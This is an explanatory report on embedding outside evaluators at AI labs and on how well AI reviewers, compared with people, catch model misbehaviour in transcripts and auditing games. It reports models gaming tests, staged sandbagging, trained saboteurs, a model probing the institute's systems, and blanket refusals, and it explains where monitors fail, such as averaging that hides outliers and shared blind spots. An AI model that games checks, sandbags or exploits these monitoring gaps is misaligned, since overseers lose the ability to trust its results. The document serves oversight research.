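Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Testers cannot examine those procedures by questioning the model. Developers have therefore begun to let outsiders work on their premises.

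Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove material in certain predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

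Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the large banks they supervise. But regulators have legal powers over banks, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

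Payment is less of a problem than it was for Gujarat's auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), says that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. However, an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle even without payment. Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

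METR published its first results on November 5, 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. A reader of Anthropic's public report would have had little basis for raising this disagreement about interpretation.

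In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose the removals and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Readers therefore know how much was left out, but must trust METR's judgment on the evidence itself.

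### Evaluators at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with it, each on a particular task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of them. Depending on the task, assessors may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible.

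METR's task is the closest to a search for novel failures. It will look for misbehaviour that "existing tests and monitors may have missed" in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain publicly how any removals affect its conclusions.

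Transluce has only six weeks for the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can examine a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of old transcripts. They may request more and will report what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn from it about a failure that occurred only in one of those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

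Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

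Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because "They tell you what you're missing." In Collins's terms, much of what employees know is relational, so an outsider may only need to ask to learn it. For example, an evaluator who had seen only the test results for the GPT-4o update in April 2025 would have found little wrong. The evaluator would have had to talk to the testers or read their messages to learn that the model felt slightly off.

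Even then, publishing the remark could be difficult. Under its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an evaluator can often use the company's records to verify a specific claim, such as that a monitor was switched off. A tester's unease is much harder to verify because the tester's own account may be the only evidence of it.

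## Tests of AI reviewers against human reviewers

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in thought that a person with enough time would have avoided most of their AI analysts' mistakes, but they did not count the mistakes. Other groups have measured such mistakes by giving AI reviewers transcripts that people had already read, or models in which testers had planted a flaw. AI reviewers often do well when told what to look for, but there is much less evidence on whether they report failures they weren't told to look for.

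### From transcript to verdict

As CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains, it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for staff to read every transcript in search of cheating. It built an AI reviewer that works in four steps:

1. Staff write instructions. These list the known ways of cheating on a particular test, with examples of what does and does not count, and add an "other" category.
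2. Software combines the instructions with the transcript, the score and information about the intended solution.
3. Three language models read this package. For each category that applies, a model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. Software averages the confidence scores and keeps the transcripts that reach a threshold, which CAISI set at 5.

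In a typical oversight pipeline, a person then reads some or all of the transcripts above the threshold.

A novel failure can be missed at any of these points. The "other" category helps, but it covers only other kinds of cheating. If a model solves the task honestly but deletes a user's files along the way, the instructions give the reviewer no reason to report it. The transcript also omits anything the logging software did not record. Suppose one of the three models flags something strange with a score of 9 and the other two do not mention it. If silence counts as zero, the average is 3 and the transcript does not reach the person who does the final review, so she can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch this failure.

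The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, advises developers to check some of an AI reviewer's results against human labels, and to have several people label cases where the judgment is subjective. This comparison shows how well the reviewer follows its instructions, but not whether the instructions leave something out.

Without AI reviewers, nobody would read most transcripts. A person who reads 100 out of 10,000 transcripts has a 1% chance of seeing any particular one, and will probably read the last few less carefully than the first. An AI reviewer can read all 10,000 and apply the same instructions to each.

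### Transcripts that people had labelled

METR was using AI reviewers to look for cheating before it had a good set of labels to check them against. To provide those labels, it built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, judged 1,014 harmless, and found behaviour that could distort a test in the other 1,676.

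METR had staged most of this behaviour. It searched existing transcripts for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model delete any mention of those instructions from the written reasoning. Of the examples, 1,505 were staged and only about 170 arose naturally, most of them involving cheating.

The best AI reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. They detected sandbagging well only when they could read the model's private reasoning. Access to it made little difference for detecting cheating, which usually leaves traces in the code.

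These rates are good enough to save people a lot of reading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a reviewer catches 85 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Staff then have to read 580 transcripts instead of 10,000, although only about one in seven will contain cheating. The 15 missed transcripts will be among the 9,420 that nobody reads.

MALT cannot show whether people are better reviewers than AI, because its human labels are treated as the correct answers. METR found most of its natural examples by looking for unusually high scores, searching for words such as "hack" and using AI to sort transcripts. Cheating that these methods missed is absent from the examples. METR expects about 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless are mislabeled. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, almost three times the number of natural examples it confirmed.

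The people doing the labelling noticed behaviour outside METR's original categories, such as models trying every possible answer in turn and models writing that a task looked like a test. METR added labels for both but did not report whether an AI reviewer given the original list would have mentioned them.

A reviewer's score on older transcripts may also overstate its performance on newer ones, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

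### How much depends on catching the cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much overlooked cheating can inflate a test result. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, and above 270 hours when it counted the same attempts as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, but a tester whose reviewer had overlooked the cheating would have obtained the higher one without knowing anything was wrong.

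The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how staff revised an AI reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. The reviewer may still miss some cases, so the institute treats its counts as minimums. People also review transcripts before the institute publishes any estimate of what a model can do.

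In one of the institute's tests, staff accidentally made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The alert did not depend on a human or an AI reading the transcript.

### What reading 6,390 transcripts turned up

The UK AI Security Institute had earlier combined human reading with automated counting. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* introduces the study, which was published in October 2025. Nine models attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long.

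Staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They noticed that one model, which the institute calls B4, kept refusing the tasks. It submitted its refusals through the answer tool, so the software recorded them as wrong answers. Other models gave up after summarising their progress, asking the user for help or declaring the task impossible.

Software then measured how common these problems were. In about 30% of B4's transcripts, nearly every message was some version of an apology and a refusal. The model used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its low pass rate was therefore poor evidence of what it could do, and the UK AI Security Institute called this a serious fault in its results.

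Finding a problem this common did not require reading many transcripts. If 30% of a model's transcripts contain a failure, a person who reads ten at random has a 97% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only one transcript in 1,000 contains it, the chance falls to 1%. Staff read only failed attempts in this first step, so they would have missed any attempt in which a model succeeded by cheating.

The AI reviewer was used after people had read the sample, and it mostly measured what they had already noticed. One reader suspected that a model wrote in an oddly emotional way (it began one message "My dearest friend"). The AI reviewer confirmed that about 30% of that model's messages used emotional or idiomatic language. But it could choose only from a fixed list of tags, which staff had written after reading the sample. The institute calls this a limitation and suggests that a better reviewer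 could propose new features itself.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. The planted flaw serves as an answer key that does not depend on human readers. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, the model had learned to pursue high ratings from the systems that scored it and to keep this secret. Three of the four human teams found the flaw.

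Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings.

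Four human teams are too few for a precise comparison. If each team had the combined agents' 42% chance of success, at least three of the four would still succeed about 20% of the time. If each had the single agent's 13% chance, that would happen less than 1% of the time. So the human teams were almost certainly better than the single agent, but perhaps not better than the combined agents. Anthropic had used this game while developing its agents, which may have improved their results.

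One of Anthropic's other agents received the name of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and had to build a test for it. Its tests correctly separated models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and looked for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours without being told what they were, but a person had to go through the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The two tasks differed too much for the gap between 88% and 70% to show how much harder it is to find an unnamed flaw.

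### A saboteur lost in the average

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer game that shows what the person reading those transcripts can add. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does similar audits for real releases, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and he got all five right.

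The automated auditor's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage when it scored individual transcripts, but the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of scores into averages and a summary.

In an invented example, 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. Those 20 raise the overall average only from 2.00 to 2.07. Bowman found the actual sabotage by opening the highest-scoring transcripts. He found many of these through a score for "bizarre" behaviour, a category broad enough to include things nobody had listed.

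The result does not show that such an audit always needs a person. The two harmless models also behaved oddly, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with Anthropic's ordinary released model. A developer could change the software to report the worst transcripts as well as the average. Bowman also knew he was looking for sabotage, so the game tested how well he could find a known failure.

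### Seeing the evidence and drawing the wrong conclusion

People cannot play the same auditing game again once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this to run auditing games on a larger scale. They planted 14 flaws, each in four different ways, to make 56 models. One model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. Another favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

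The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025. It could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. By only chatting with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had planted the flaw.

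Several failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. In some runs, the agent received summaries that described this directly, but the agent reported sycophancy instead. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

Those summaries came from an automated tool that had already tested each model for a range of worrying behaviour. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents that did not. They found one flaw, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without the summaries. But they found another, withholding information to protect animals, in 37 runs, compared with 60. This resembles automation bias in people, because help with some failures drew the agents' attention away from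 others.

A stronger model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, and real flaws may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. No people played these games, so the results cannot show whether human auditors would have made the same mistakes.

### Reporting what nobody named

One small experiment tested whether an AI reviewer would recognise a failure without a description of it. Some models had cheated on SWE-bench, a test in which they must fix faults in real software. They found the official repair in the project's saved history and copied it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such step to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was suspicious. Claude called it "a routine investigation step". After reading a description of the trick, it recognised the problem at once.

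This was a single case, and since programmers often look at a project's history, a person who saw only that step might also have passed it. The step is suspicious only to someone who knows that the history contains the answer, or who notices that one model consults it far more often than others.

Zhong and colleagues built their tool, Hodoscope, around that second clue. A language model summarises every action in a set of transcripts in about 20 words, leaving out details such as file names. Software then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together, and calculates for each point

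difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

A group might be all the actions of one model. A large difference means that model is doing something the others rarely do. A person, not the tool, decides whether this is bad after clicking on a few examples.

The researchers used the tool on Commit0, a test in which models must rewrite code that the organisers have removed. One cluster stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, a model that had been recovering the original code from the project's history. The organisers had not known this was possible. After they closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 points. Finding the loophole took less than ten minutes of human reading.

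In repeated trials on three sets of transcripts, a person following the tool's suggestions would have reached a real case of cheating within about four actions. Someone choosing actions at random would have needed between 6 and 91.

Hodoscope is the best available evidence that software can help people find failures nobody listed, although the loophole in Commit0 was a known trick in a new setting. The method misses cheating that every model does in the same way, because it relies on differences between models. It also misses a single dangerous act, because one act does not form a cluster. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether an AI reviewer given the same map could have done the human reviewer's part.

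The researchers also tested giving reviewers examples of the cheating that people had found with the tool. Six examples helped older models. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-4.1 went from catching 36% of the cheating to 44%. But GPT-5.4-mini, which had caught 86% with general instructions, caught only 58% with the examples. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on particular patterns. If so, adding every newly discovered failure to a reviewer's instructions could make it worse at finding new kinds of failure.

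*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a more open-ended method. A language model describes each agent's behaviour in its own words, and software groups similar descriptions. The paper found that, under ordinary conditions, agents in about three-quarters of runs checked only the format of their answers, not whether they were right. The last step merges the groups into at most eight categories and folds any label that is too specific into a broader one. This gives a clear picture of common behaviour, but a strange act in three runs out of thousands could easily be lost.

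### Paying people to beat the machine

An older approach gives people a reason to look for a model's unknown errors. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described a system for testing software that detected hate speech and adult content on web pages. They explained that random checks were impractical because, if one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the software is right 95% of the time, a person must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the software missed.

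Instead, they paid members of the public to find pages that the software would get wrong. The payment rose with the software's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. Other people checked each submission.

The first versions failed. Participants did not know whether they were succeeding, because the checks took up to several hours, so the researchers had the software show its verdict immediately. Participants then submitted harmless pages that the software had wrongly flagged, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed, so the researchers had to make finding each kind of error a separate task.

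In the final version, 27% of the hate speech submissions were real errors, compared with 9% of pages in an ordinary sample across all levels of confidence. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The software had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that participants found. Many of the errors formed patterns, which suggests participants had found whole types of page the software did not recognise.

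These percentages leave out the time participants spent searching before they submitted anything, so they do not show that the method was cheaper. Participants also knew they were looking for hate speech. They could discover an unfamiliar kind, such as hatred of people with dwarfism, but had no reason to report a different sort of harm. A developer could widen the task by paying testers for any behaviour that the AI reviewer had passed but experienced staff agree is a problem. Testers who felt the kind of vague unease that OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o could then also be paid, provided they followed it up and found an example.

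Software can guide a person's search for a model's confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that groups cases by their features and the model's confidence. A person checks a few cases from different groups, and the software sends her more from the groups where she finds confident errors. This works when the errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish them from other cases.

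### When reviewers share blind spots

Developers often use several AI reviewers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. If two reviewers each miss 10% of failures and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they are exactly alike, both will miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. For cases in between, when each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is r,

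share both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

The table applies this to 1,000 failures. The correlation of 0.39 comes from a study of real models, described below. The person in the last row is hypothetical.

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Failures both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 100 |
| AI with unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| AI with typical shared errors | 10% | 0.39 | 45 |
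| Exact copy of the first | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Person with unrelated errors | 40% | 0 | 40 |

The person misses four times as many failures as the second AI, but she is slightly more useful as a second reviewer because she misses different ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.39. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had each labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli calculates the number of independent opinions in a panel of k reviewers as

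k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent opinions. Under this formula, adding more similar models would never raise the number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. On another set of examples, the best single model was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the panel.

Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, so people also share errors, but apparently fewer. However, the comparison is biased in the annotators' favor because the right answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose.

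*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the errors the judges shared.

AI reviewers may also be too generous to models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared nine AI judges with 39 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured similarity by how much more often two models' answers agreed than would be expected by chance, given each model's accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, for example, marked a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and a more capable model from another family as right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice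 version of the test, the two models scored 41% and 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A more capable reviewer may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with other models.

All of these studies used questions with known answers, not long transcripts or novel failures. Reviewers' misses may overlap even more on a novel failure, since none has seen an example, but nobody has measured this.

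A human reader can make up for shared blind spots only if she reads some of the transcripts that the AI reviewers passed. A tool such as Hodoscope could help her choose them by pointing her to unusual behaviour without first classifying it as good or bad.
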